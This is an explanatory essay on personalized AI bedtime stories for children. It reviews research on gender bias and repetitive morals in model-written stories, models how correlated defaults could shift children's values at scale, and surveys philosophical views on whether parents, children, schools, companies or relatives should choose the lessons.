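Printed books also show gender bias. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, had earlier examined 300 popular children's books with journalists from The Pudding, an online magazine. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Children's Stories Contain Bizarre Patterns* that animals in those books were "he" twice as often as "she". The University of Washington (2026), where Walsh works, reports that frogs and wolves were male more than 90 percent of the time, while cats, ducks and birds were female slightly more often than male.

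Walsh says the models amplify human biases and also distort them in unexpected ways. The fairest comparison uses only stories about animals going to the river, because the adults wrote no others, and it supports the second claim better than the first. In the models' river stories, 32 percent of the animals were male and 3 percent were female. The models wrote a smaller share of male animals than the adults did, but almost no female ones. Among animals with a gender, 92 percent of the models' were male, compared with 75 percent of the adults'.

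Finkley and colleagues suspect developers have trained models to avoid assuming a gender. If so, the training seems to have replaced "she" with "it" more often than it replaced "he". Two models from the same company, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, differed by 25 percentage points in how often they wrote male animals, which suggests later training affects the genders models choose. But the researchers can't see how companies trained most of these models, and other differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 could explain the gap.

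The test used continuations of up to three sentences and didn't mention children, so complete bedtime stories might differ. GeekWire asked Gemini Storybook for three children's stories, about a bear, a bird and a cat, and all three animals were male. That fits the pattern, but three stories are too few to confirm it.

### Similar plots and safe morals

A parent who asks for a new story every night may keep getting similar ones. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by 10 models with stories people had posted on an online writing forum, using the same 44 prompts. In one test, people read a model's story and chose whether a story by another model or one by a person was more like it. They chose the other model's story 91 percent of the time. The test included only 28 comparisons, but a much larger set of automated comparisons gave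 similar results.

When an AI model repeats a plot, it can also repeat a moral. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of them, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones relearn traditional dances at a festival. Romance was almost absent, and the model softened real conflicts. These stories weren't for children, but their usual lesson, that people should value their home and its past, would suit a bedtime story app.

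Popular Chinese models may repeat a different plot. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that they tend to write about a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports that most stories by people leave something about the characters unresolved, while AI-written characters are more likely to reach a definite conclusion. AI-written characters are also more often symbolic, which may hint at a lesson.

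Wu and Piper come closest to measuring morals directly, although the models they tested interpreted stories instead of writing them. They translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages, then asked people and models for the moral of each story. GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers varied less between languages than people's did. For one novel, GPT-4o's answers mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. The two models' answers expressed widely shared values, such as security and concern for others, more often than people's did, and power and pleasure less often. The researchers used AI to identify the values, so the exact frequencies are uncertain.

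People who compared morals written by GPT-4o and by humans preferred GPT-4o's. If the people who judge answers during training have similar tastes, they may push models further toward these values. Few parents would object to stories about kindness and safety, but a child who hears only such stories may seldom meet a hero who wants to win, has fun for no particular reason or leaves home for good.

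### Other languages and other countries' models

Most of this research is on English stories, which can be a poor guide to stories in other languages. For *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages with one Chinese model, Qwen 3, and two American ones from Meta's Llama family. They always asked for a story with positive values for a six-year-old.

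Qwen and the larger Llama model both used more words about warmth and relationships in stories for girls, in every language. They differed more in how they described boys. Qwen tended to associate boys with intellect, especially in Arabic and Russian, and Llama with taking action, especially in Japanese and Spanish. Qwen's patterns were similar across most languages, while Llama's patterns in English had little in common with those in several other languages. A company that tested an app built on Llama only in English could miss patterns in the app's Spanish or Japanese stories.

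These differences can't be attributed to the models' countries, because the study included only one company from each. Some families may also have trouble getting stories in their own language. When the researchers asked for stories in Swahili, only 49 percent of the results were recognizably in Swahili.

### Can better instructions change the defaults?

Parents can often change a default easily once they notice it. If a parent asks for a female bear in a Cairo apartment block, the model is unlikely to write about a male bear in the desert. It is harder to change a pattern that nobody has noticed, or to get a model to vary its stories in general.

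The wording of a request can change the gender balance of a story even when it doesn't mention gender. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, analyzed 148,082 simple stories by five models. When they asked GPT-4o for a story a child could understand, about 72 percent of the gendered words, such as names and titles, were male. Adding one character trait or type of ending to the request lowered this to 64 percent on average. The male share also fell in three of the other models, but it rose in the smallest one, from 47 to 59 percent.

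The share of male characters in GPT-4o's stories also varied with the trait. It fell to about 61 percent for traits stereotypically associated with women, such as empathy, and rose to about 76 percent for stereotypically male traits, such as assertiveness. A parent who picks a lesson from a menu may therefore also influence how many girls are in the story.

The sameness of AI stories is harder to change. Thennal and Hatzel showed models the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. The new stories were somewhat more varied, but they were still much more like other AI stories than like stories by people. Increasing the randomness of the models' word choices made little difference, except in a model that hadn't gone through the later stages of training.

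Muthukumarana and colleagues could easily tell from the internal activity of a small Llama model whether a story was for a daughter or a son. But swapping that activity between the two kinds of request had no reliable effect on the words they were counting.

None of these researchers tested a general instruction such as "avoid stereotypes" in a real story app. A company could test this by sending the same requests with and without the instruction and comparing the stories. This should be affordable, since Hamilton and Mimno paid $180 for their 20,000 stories.

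## Would millions of such stories shift the values of a generation?

Personalized AI stories are probably not shifting a generation's values at present, because few young children seem to hear them regularly and nobody has shown that their effects last. But an effect too small for any parent to notice could still matter if it shifted the values of millions of children in the same direction, and the models that write these stories tend to repeat the same plots and morals.

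The stories would count as shaping values at scale only if five conditions were met. Many children would have to hear them, and hear them often. The stories would have to push most of these children in the same direction, and the effect would have to last after the stories stopped. Finally, that direction would have to come from something the families share, such as one company's instructions or one model's tendencies. If millions of parents each asked for stories about kindness, the stories would mainly pass on a value those parents already held.

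### A small shift in 10 million children

Suppose AI stories make children slightly more cautious, by *d* = 0.1, and caution follows a bell curve. Nobody has measured such an effect, so the number is only an illustration. The average child would become more cautious than 54 percent of children used to be, up from 50 percent, a change too small for her parents to notice. The table shows the effect of the same shift on 10 million children.

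| Children's level of caution | Share before | Share after | Change in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation above the old average | 15.87% | 18.41% | About 254,000 more |
| More than 2 standard deviations above it | 2.28% | 2.87% | About 60,000 more |
| More than 2 standard deviations below it | 2.28% | 1.79% | About 49,000 fewer |

A small change in an average has proportionally larger effects at the extremes. The group more than two standard deviations above the original average grows by about a quarter, while the larger group more than one standard deviation above it grows by 16 percent.

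Still, the 60,000 extra children haven't changed much. They were already very cautious, and each became just slightly more so, enough to cross the cutoff. Crossing it matters if children behave differently at that level of caution, for instance if they start refusing to go to school. Otherwise, the figure of 60,000 makes a tiny change sound large.

The figure also assumes that every child hears the stories. If one in 10 does, the increase is about 6,000. Stories that reached one child in 10 would have to shift each listener by one standard deviation to move the population's average by 0.1 standard deviations. That is more than the average effect in the storybook experiments that Ciesielska and colleagues combined.

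### How many children, and how often

No company appears to have published how many young children regularly hear its AI stories, and surveys mostly ask about AI in general. *AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents by the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's, found that 81 percent had used AI for parenting tasks. Storytelling was not among the five most common uses, which were health information, meals, behavior advice, homework and planning activities. About a third of parents said their children used AI tools, toys or chatbots, starting at an average age of 10.

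Younger children use AI, though not necessarily for stories. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reports that 29 percent of 1,578 parents of children aged eight or younger said their child had used AI for school-related learning, in a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates children's media. When Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged nine to 17, 86 percent used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. According to ConnectSafely's *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, 75 percent of young users make things with it, but that figure combines stories with images, videos, music and apps, and most of these children are too old for bedtime stories.

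Personalized AI stories could soon reach many more children, because Google has already put its storybooks in an app that many families have. An app that reads aloud would also suit parents who don't often read to their children, and there may be more of them than there used to be. In a survey by the publisher HarperCollins, reported by Fortune, 41 percent of parents of children aged four or under read to them frequently, down from 64 percent in 2012.

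Even a nightly story would take up little of a child's day. Ten minutes a night adds up to about 60 hours a year. Children aged eight and younger spend about two and a half hours a day on screens, according to THE Journal, or roughly 900 hours a year.

The effects of nightly stories must either fade or shrink with each new story. If each story made Mina more cautious by 0.05 standard deviations and the effect never faded, a year of nightly stories would move her by an implausible 18 standard deviations.

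Suppose instead that each story adds 0.01 standard deviations and that a tenth of the accumulated effect fades every day. The total would level off at 0.1, where each night's gain equals each day's loss. If Mina's parents then deleted the app, about half of the effect would fade within a week. These numbers are invented too, but they show why frequent exposure and a lasting effect are separate conditions. A child could hear hundreds of stories, behave differently while the stories continued, and end up with the same values as before.

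### Do the stories push in the same direction?

A thousand parents who choose different lessons for their stories may influence their own children without changing the average child. One parent's stories encourage caution, another's encourage adventure, and the effects roughly cancel out. If a model adds the same lesson to all the stories, the effects of that lesson don't cancel out, and the average child may change.

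The mathematics is fairly simple. Let *N* be the number of families. Before anyone knows what the parents will choose or which defaults the model will have, each child's shift is uncertain, with variance *s*². Let *r* be the correlation between any two children's shifts. The sum of all the shifts then contains *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r* · *s*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average shift:

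*s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

If the shifts are independent, *r* is zero and the variance is *s*²/*N*, which approaches zero as more families join. If *r* is above zero, the variance approaches *r* · *s*² instead. The table shows the standard deviation of the average shift, which is roughly how far the average child is likely to move in either direction, assuming 10 million families and *s* = 0.1.

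| Correlation between families (*r*) | Typical size of the average shift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A correlation of 0.01 between choices would be almost impossible to detect by comparing a few families, but it would make the typical shift in the average about 300 times as large as if the choices were independent. Independent choices would still spread the children out slightly, adding about 5,400 to each extreme in a population of 10 million, but they would leave the average almost unchanged.

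Nobody has measured *r* for children's values. The closest evidence, on how similar the stories are, suggests that *r* is above zero. Thennal and Hatzel also found that stories by the same model were usually the most alike, so the correlation would probably be higher if most families used one company's app.

Similar requests also produce similar stories, even from different companies. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, analyzed 51,240 stories by five American and Chinese models, using 213 features of elements such as plot, characters and suspense. When two models answered the same request, their stories were about 41 percent closer than when they answered different requests on similar subjects. A parent who types a long, unusual request may therefore get a more distinctive story. But if a million parents tap "courage" and the app adds the same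 hidden page of instructions each time, switching to a competitor with similar instructions may not change the stories much.

Some researchers think that others have exaggerated how similar AI writing is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined a well-known paper that treated two answers as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The original paper's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some sameness remained. In their own experiment, 15 models wrote metaphors about time, and about 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Changing the wording of the request reliably made answers more varied.

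However, recurring settings such as rivers and lighthouses don't show that stories teach the same values. Two stories set in a lighthouse can teach opposite lessons, and a story can teach obedience in any setting. Rettberg and Wigers found better evidence of shared values, a preference for stability and tradition, but they tested only one model. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* found a plot about conquest and triumph in Chinese models, so AI stories might push children in different countries toward different values.

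### China's new textbooks

Governments have changed the views of millions of young people, and their methods give some idea of what it takes. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks that officials openly intended to shape students' beliefs. Each province switched in a particular year, so students who entered high school just before the switch used entirely different books from those who entered a year later.

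*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this timing to estimate the books' effects. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013 and compared those who had used the old books with those who had used the new ones, allowing for differences between provinces and between year groups. About 94 percent of the students picked the textbook cover that the researchers expected from their province and year.

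Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets. These attitudes moved by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers also calculated "persuasion rates", the share of students not already holding the government's preferred view who adopted it because of the new books. The median rate was 8 percent.

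The books did not achieve other goals. They had no significant effect on national identity, and attitudes toward the environment moved slightly in the wrong direction. Students were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but they were not significantly more active in politics or more likely to work with ethnic minorities.

The survey covered one of the country's most selective universities, and only 18.6 percent of its undergraduates answered. The timing of the reform still makes this unusually good evidence that reading material can change attitudes for months or years. But the students studied the books with teachers for three years before a college entrance exam. If three years of study moved their attitudes by only 0.1 to 0.2, then 0.1 is a high guess for 10 minutes a night with an app. However, these teenagers knew that the state had chosen the message, while a five-year-old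 probably wouldn't suspect that anyone had chosen the message in a story.

### Growing up under the Nazis

The Nazi case is far more extreme. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. It counted people as "committed anti-Semites" if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about Jews.

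Germans born in the 1930s were still more anti-Semitic than other Germans half a century after the Nazi regime fell. Among other Germans, 3.6 percent were committed anti-Semites, and the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s. They also scored 0.35 points higher on a broader measure that averaged seven questions. Other figures in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which makes the effect size roughly *d* = 0.3.

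Shifting a bell curve by 0.3 standard deviations would raise the share of people at the extreme from 3.6 percent to about 7 percent, but the researchers' estimates imply a rise to 9.4 percent. The two measures use different questions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that indoctrination can increase extremism more than a uniform shift would, perhaps because some people respond much more strongly than others.

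The increase was greatest in places where many people had voted for anti-Semitic parties before the First World War. Local numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members didn't explain it, so Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organizations mattered more than broadcasts and films. They reached this conclusion partly by elimination, because children went to Nazi schools in every region, which left none for comparison. People born in the 1930s also lived through war and defeat as children, which may have affected their views too.

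No bedtime app has the power of the Nazi regime, which controlled the schools, made membership of the Hitler Youth compulsory and punished dissent. Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth member, later wrote that children had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition. A parent who dislikes an AI story can close the app without risking anything. But AI stories may also work best where people already believe some of the message. A story that appeals to a family's existing prejudices could have more effect than one that contradicts them, and an app personalized to the family might be more likely to produce such a story.

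### Kind television and violent games

Entertainment is a closer comparison than a dictatorship's schools, since nobody forces children to watch or play. A 2018 meta-analysis of 72 studies found that people who saw more media showing helping and kindness tended to help more, feel more concern for others and behave less aggressively. The effects were stronger for helping strangers than for helping anyone else. The meta-analysis found effects on helping and kind thoughts, but not on donating or volunteering, which usually take more time or money.

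*Video games do affect social outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 98 studies with 36,965 participants, found that playing games about helping others makes people behave more kindly and that playing violent games does the opposite. It reports both short- and long-term effects. The long-term ones are probably small. Washington State Magazine describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies, led by psychologist Jay Hull, that found a small increase in physical aggression among young people who played violent games. Another meta-analysis, covering about 21,000 young people, found a correlation of 0.059 between playing aggressive games and later aggression, which accounts for about a third of 1 percent of the differences in later aggression. The correlation was weaker in studies that followed participants for longer.

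A short story might well influence a child less than a favorite game, which can take up hours a day. But a parent often reads the story aloud and approves of its lesson, while few parents approve of what a violent game teaches. None of this research compared media made for one child with media made for everyone.

### Stories that nobody else hears

A textbook or a best-selling picture book is the same for every reader, so other people can check it. Cantoni and colleagues counted uses of the word "election" in the Chinese textbooks and found two in the old one and 120 in the new one. Journalists counted the male and female animals in 300 popular children's books. A librarian can decline to buy a book, and a parent who dislikes its moral can warn other parents about it by name.

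Personalized stories make a shared message much harder to detect. Suppose Mina's app tells her a story in which a rabbit gets lost because he questioned his teacher, and Theo's tells him one in which a pirate sinks his ship by ignoring the captain. Each family sees one harmless adventure. The shared lesson, that children should do what they are told, becomes clear only when someone compares thousands of stories, and only the company has them. Outside researchers can't easily recreate them without the app's hidden instructions and the children's profiles.

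Children also lose shared stories to talk about. If everyone in a class knows "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the teacher can refer to it without retelling it, and Mina may discover that Theo felt sorry for the boy while she felt sorry for the sheep. They can't compare reactions to a story only Mina has heard. Nobody appears to have measured whether personalized stories reduce such conversations, or how much the conversations affect children's values.

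Public stories aren't necessarily safer than private ones. Everyone in China could read the new textbooks, and students knew the Communist Party was behind them, yet their attitudes still changed. Criticism protects children only if adults are free to voice it and have some power to change what children read. Parents have always made up private stories, but these differed from one home to the next, so *r* in the formula was low. Personalized AI stories could be as private as a parent's story and as uniform as a textbook, which is an unusual combination.

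### How worried should people be?

Personalized stories could be worrying even if their effect is small and no company has bad intentions. A few models could write stories for a large share of the world's children, at an age when most don't recognize persuasion, and repeat a moral that nobody deliberately chose. A company could also change that moral for every family overnight. Researchers might miss a small effect, because a simple experiment needs about 1,570 children in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting *d* = 0.1. Most experiments on moral stories have fewer than 300 children in total, so their failure to find a small effect is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

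One reason not to worry is that some children are bored by these books after one reading. Parents also choose different lessons, skip pages and disagree aloud with what they read. Siblings, friends, teachers and 900 hours a year of screen time influence children too, often in other directions. Even the Chinese government, with compulsory lessons and an exam, changed only some of the attitudes it targeted.

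On present evidence, skeptics are right to doubt that today's products will shift a generation's values. The case for concern is stronger if a single storyteller, built into a popular toy or assistant, became part of most children's evenings. The number of children reached could change fastest, and the stories already promote similar values to some extent. The largest unknown is whether the effect would last, which would take years to find out.

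The effect also depends on what the AI story replaces. If Mina would otherwise have heard a picture book about kindness, an AI story about kindness changes very little. If her grandfather would have told her about leaving his village at 16 against his parents' wishes, she loses a story that no model was likely to write. Losing such family stories could make a generation more alike, even if the AI stories persuaded nobody.

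## Who should choose the lessons?

Parents have the strongest claim to choose the lessons in their children's stories, but most philosophers who defend that claim also limit it. Companies have the weakest claim, although their instructions and models determine much of what each story teaches. Most of the philosophy is about religion, schools and printed books, so applying it to a story app takes some guesswork.

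Who should choose a story's lesson depends largely on what the lesson is. Almost everyone agrees that children should learn not to hit, but thoughtful people disagree about whether a religious life is better than a secular one, whether eating meat is wrong, and how much to value hard work. Philosophers call views on such questions "comprehensive", and most of the argument is about who may pass them on to children.

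### Parents

In *Legitimate Parental Partiality* (2009), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift ask which activities parents must be free to do with their children for the relationship to flourish, even if those activities give some children an unfair advantage. They include reading bedtime stories but not paying for an elite private school, and they say parents should have "considerable discretion over which books to read". The parent gives the child undivided attention, calms her, and shares a story they can talk about later. A parent who couldn't share what he finds valuable would struggle to be close to his child, and both would lose by it.

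This argument supports some uses of a story app better than others. If Mina's mother picks "honesty", reads the story on Mina's bed and talks about it with her, she does nearly everything that Brighouse and Swift describe. If Mina instead listens alone to a synthetic voice reading it, very little of that happens. Her mother may still have a right to choose the story, but she can't base that right on closeness.

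The political theorist William Galston (2012) offers a broader defense in *Parents, Government, and Children*. He values "expressive liberty", the freedom to live by your own deepest understanding of what gives life meaning, and considers raising children an important part of it. This liberty has limits, because a child is a separate person and society needs some civil order. *Parental Rights*, a statement by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research group, is firmer. It calls directing a child's upbringing a fundamental right that the state must respect unless it has a compelling case.

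Matthew Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, thinks parents have much less freedom than this. Clayton compares parents to the state. Because the state has power over people who never chose to live under it, it should govern by principles they can accept whatever their religion. Parents also have power over children who didn't choose them. A four-year-old doesn't yet have considered beliefs that would let her object to her parents' religion, but the adult she becomes can object, and her parents can't predict what she will believe. Since they can raise her well without enrolling her in a religion, they have a strong reason not to enroll her in one. The same applies to atheism and to controversial ideals about sexuality or careers.

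Clayton does allow parents to teach justice and good moral habits, so they may choose "honesty" as a lesson. But he would object to a story in which Mina prays for courage and receives it if her parents chose it to make her a believer. Parents who chose the same story to show Mina what her neighbors believe would not be enrolling her in a religion.

Many parents would find this rule impossible to follow. In *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl, 2025), the philosopher Sabine Hohl proposes a middle position in which parents may try to influence their children's values but not to control them. Clayton has compared choosing a child's values to operating on a patient in a coma, who can't consent. Hohl replies that children, unlike the patient, are awake and can ask questions and argue, and that they form values long before they could consent to anything.

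Hohl sets five conditions for parents who want to pass on their views:

- They encourage the child to ask questions and reflect.
- They tell the truth about their own views and other people's.
- They don't punish the child for disagreeing.
- They don't tell her to show outward loyalty to their views.
- They respect values that differ from their own.

Parents must also make sure that people they don't control have a significant influence on Mina. A parent who sets an app to teach her own opinions and lets Mina hear no others would fail this requirement, however gentle the stories were.

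These conditions suit a bedtime app well because a parent can meet most of them by talking about the story afterward, though telling the truth may be harder. *AutiHero* (2025) describes a system that helps parents create stories for their autistic children, and two of the parents wanted more dramatic outcomes, such as injuries, for risky behavior. A story about a child falling from a high wall may be fair warning, because climbing one is dangerous, but the stories are misleading if every child who disobeys ends up in hospital.

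Parents also disagree about whether a story needs a lesson at all. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children*, interviewed parents in China while developing StoryMate, a chatbot that discusses existing books with children. One parent said that "the story is just a story" and that children decide for themselves what to take from it. Others wanted to stop and discuss subjects beyond the plot, and one of them mentioned moral lessons. The researchers interviewed six parents before building StoryMate and 14 when they tested it, too few to show which attitude is more common. Nobody appears to have asked large numbers of parents in different countries which values they want AI stories to teach.

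### The child

In 1980, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. As Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, this right is made up of what Feinberg called "rights-in-trust", which adults can violate before the child is able to use them. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) notes that Feinberg compares the adult's role to a trustee's. A trustee protects the child's rights partly from the child herself, and presumably also from her parents.

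It is less clear how open the future has to be. Millum distinguishes three versions of the right to an open future. The table applies them to an invented case in which Mina spends a year hearing stories that praise people who never leave their village.

| Version | What adults owe the child | Are the village stories acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | As many open options as possible | No, if they make her less able to choose any other life |
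| Moderate | A reasonable range of options and skills | Yes, if she also learns about other lives |
| Weak | The chance to develop the ability to choose | Yes, unless they discourage her from thinking for herself |

Millum argues that Feinberg never showed that the strong version exists, and reconstructs the argument in five steps:

1. Autonomy rights protect certain choices.
2. Nobody else may make a protected choice for you without a very strong justification.
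3. Children who become autonomous adults will have these rights.
4. It will therefore be wrong, at that time, to make those choices for them.
5. It is therefore wrong to make those choices for them now.

The last step doesn't follow, because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now, and a young child isn't yet autonomous. Millum compares this to borrowing a pen. If the owner says yes today, you may take it, even if he would say no tomorrow. The legs example doesn't support that step either, because cutting off a baby's legs violates rights she already has.

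The moderate version is more plausible, but Feinberg gives no method for deciding which options belong in a "reasonable range", so the answer depends entirely on other moral ideas that people bring in. *No right to an open future* similarly concludes that any justified claims made in the right's name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Galston also doubts that the right exists.

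These criticisms make the right a poor source of detailed rules for stories. They don't affect the weak version, which few people dispute and which still has consequences for a story app. If a story makes Mina prefer villages to cities, she can change her mind later, but stories that teach her never to question an adult could weaken her ability to reconsider that preference or any other.

Adults can also consider what children want now without letting them make every decision. A five-year-old who hates sharing might never choose a story about it, but she can choose the hero, the setting and what happens next. In *AutiHero*, parents picked the behavior each story was about, and children explored it through more than one path. Most parents encouraged their children to try the alternative path as well, to see where a different choice led.

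Kucirkova argues in the trade magazine The Bookseller that adults should let children create stories with AI instead of only receiving them. Kucirkova writes that AI stories reflect adult ideology, consciously and unconsciously, and that adults overlook children's views as they rush AI into classrooms.

There is very little evidence about which lessons children would choose. Eleven of the 12 children who tried StoryMate said they liked it and wanted it as a reading companion, but the researchers asked simple questions about the tool, not about its values.

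### Schools and the state

The political theorist Amy Gutmann, in *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), argues that everyone has a stake in what children learn, because children will grow up to govern society. She concludes that parents, teachers and the public should share authority over education, and that no group should have the final say on everything. Under her principle of "nonrepression", none of them may use education to stop children from thinking rationally about different ways of life, and under "nondiscrimination", every child must receive an education that meets that standard.

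Nonrepression requires schools to teach the virtues that people need to discuss their differences, such as truthfulness, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect, so it doesn't require schools to be neutral. *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education* (Hauptli, 2026) quotes a passage in which Gutmann adds that children must encounter ways of life different from their parents'. If parents had all the authority, some children never would. In *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*, Gutmann (2010) says that minority cultures also deserve public respect, but only for practices that treat people as equal citizens.

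Some families see this kind of education as an attack on their values. Stolzenberg (1993), in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, takes seriously a complaint by fundamentalist Christians and other close-knit communities that liberal schools indoctrinate their children in tolerance. *Freedom of Religion and Children* describes a court case in which parents objected to elementary school reading books that encouraged tolerance of opposing views and had characters who questioned parental authority.

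A school that used AI stories would also face objections whatever default it chose. Some families would object if the heroes questioned their parents, and others if the heroes always obeyed. Gutmann argues that a democracy can openly favor some virtues as long as citizens can debate them and children can learn to criticize them. That is a good answer for a school, because parents can ask to see the stories and complain to officials they may have helped elect.

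Personalization makes some school stories harder to justify. *Freedom of Conscience* (Galston, 2004) discusses two cases about saluting the American flag, which Jehovah's Witnesses regard as idolatry. In 1940 the Supreme Court allowed a Pennsylvania school board to require pupils to salute, but it reversed itself three years later in a case from West Virginia. Galston accepts that a state may educate children to be patriotic, but thinks it needs a far stronger reason to make them declare something they don't believe.

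Mina's family might belong to a religion that forbids saluting the flag. If her school gave her an AI story in which she salutes it, the story would show her breaking that rule, and perhaps enjoying it, though it wouldn't force her to do anything. The school could teach the same lesson with a story about an invented child.

The state has a much weaker claim to choose the stories children hear at home than those they hear in class. Gutmann defends the right of citizens to decide how children are educated outside the home and leaves nurturing to parents. The state may also gain less from choosing the lessons than it expects. Gutmann cites studies in which ordinary American civics courses had little effect on political knowledge or tolerance, and recommends lessons in which students argue with one another. A teacher could follow that advice by giving the class an AI story with two endings and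 asking which is fairer.

### Companies, models and sponsors

A company that sells AI stories can't avoid influencing their lessons, because its model fills in whatever the parent leaves open. The company can also test thousands of stories or hire child psychologists, which most parents can't do. It has good reason to refuse to write a story that would frighten a child into keeping an adult's secret.

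These are reasons for a company to set limits and choose mild defaults, but they don't entitle it to promote values that families disagree about. A company has no close relationship with Mina that would suffer if it didn't try to shape her values, and voters can't replace its managers as they can a school board. Gutmann rejects claims to authority over education by "self-appointed vanguards who shield themselves from public accountability", and a company that keeps its instructions secret fits that description well. Parents can switch to another app, but they are unlikely to do so over a default they can't see.

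The model has no claim of its own to choose Mina's lessons, because it isn't responsible for her and can't be held accountable for what happens to her. If a lesson comes from patterns in the training data, nobody chose it, and being common in old stories doesn't make it right for her.

Clayton (2025) argues in *Independence for Children* that parents and others owe children an upbringing based on ideals the children can later accept, whatever religion or way of life they adopt. This standard may suit companies better than parents. A company that serves families of every religion could follow it by sticking to widely shared lessons unless a parent asks for something else. But models already favor safe, widely shared morals, so this policy could make their stories even more alike.

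A company could also sell the choice of lesson. Suppose a bank pays a story app to offer "saving" as a free theme, and Mina's hero keeps her coins in a talking piggy bank. Thrift may be a useful lesson, and the bank's money may let poorer families use the app, but the bank chose this lesson over others to win customers. The story is also unlikely to mention that some families have nothing left to save. Omissions like this can mislead children even if every sentence in the story is reasonable.

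A church, a government or a political party could also sponsor a theme or build its own app. No published study appears to have examined personalized AI stories for children from such groups. The most important question would be whether the parents knew who was behind the stories. Parents who download an openly Catholic or vegan story app are using their own authority, and Galston would defend the group that made it. But if parents pick "courage" from a general menu and get a party's idea of a brave citizen, they have lost some of that authority without realizing it. Clayton would object to both apps, because the child's claim to independence doesn't depend on who paid for the story.

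### Relatives

Relatives have a better claim than companies to choose the lessons, because they have a relationship with the child. Brighouse and Swift say that one of the goods families provide is a sense of continuity with the past, which children gain by knowing their own family. Hohl's argument also supports grandparents. If parents must let people they don't control influence their children, a grandmother whose religion or politics differ from theirs may be good for Mina.

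That doesn't entitle her to override the parents on how she does it. She can tell Mina what she believes and why, and Mina can ask her questions. If she secretly orders a book in which Mina is baptized, Mina sees herself accepting a belief she may never have considered, and her parents have to explain it. Ordering the book also gives the company Mina's name and photo, which her parents may have refused to share.

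So far, the public quarrels seem to be about that second problem. In *Why Grandmaslop is Making People Grumble*, written for a website run by the American Christian organization Focus on the Family, Hoose (2026) reports complaints about ugly images and privacy in grandparents' AI books, and asks how much time families actually spend together. The article covers these issues rather than the concerns about values one might expect from such a publisher. Parents may not mind the lessons, or they may object to the photos before they get as far as the lessons.

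### When is a lesson indoctrination or manipulation?

People often accuse stories they dislike of indoctrinating children, but philosophers disagree about what the word means. There are four main accounts:

- **Content:** teaching a disputed doctrine, usually religious or political, as if it were certain.
- **Method:** teaching in a way that discourages questions, for example through threats or constant repetition.
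- **Intention:** wanting the child to hold a belief whatever the evidence against it.
- **Outcome:** leaving the child unable or unwilling to reconsider the belief.

On one common account of manipulation, manipulators bypass a person's reason, perhaps by playing on fear or affection. On another, they influence someone in a way she doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover.

The table applies these accounts to three cases: Mina's mother picks "honesty", an app's stories favor obedience by default, and the bank pays for "saving".

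| Account | Mother picks "honesty" | Default favors obedience | Bank pays for "saving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoctrination: content | No | Yes, if the lesson is "always obey adults" | Probably not |
| Indoctrination: method | No, if she invites questions | Probably, if it recurs nightly and nobody discusses it | Only if nobody discusses it |
| Indoctrination: intention | Usually not | Not if it arose by accident | Perhaps, if the bank wants loyalty regardless of reasons |
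| Indoctrination: outcome | Unlikely | Possible, if Mina learns not to ask questions | Unlikely |
| Manipulation: bypassing reason | Only if the story relies on fear or reward | Likely, if disobedient heroes keep getting hurt | Likely, if the charming piggy bank does the persuading |
| Manipulation: hidden influence | Hidden from Mina only | Hidden from Mina and her mother | Hidden from both, unless the app names the bank |

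Teaching honesty is acceptable on almost every account of indoctrination. The accounts disagree most about teaching obedience. If the model picked up the pattern from old stories, nobody intended it, so on the intention account nobody is indoctrinating Mina. Yet she hears the same stories she would hear if an executive had ordered them. The intention account is useful for deciding whom to blame, but it is a poor guide to how the stories might affect her. Even on that account, the company is no longer excused once somebody there notices the pattern and decides to leave it in.

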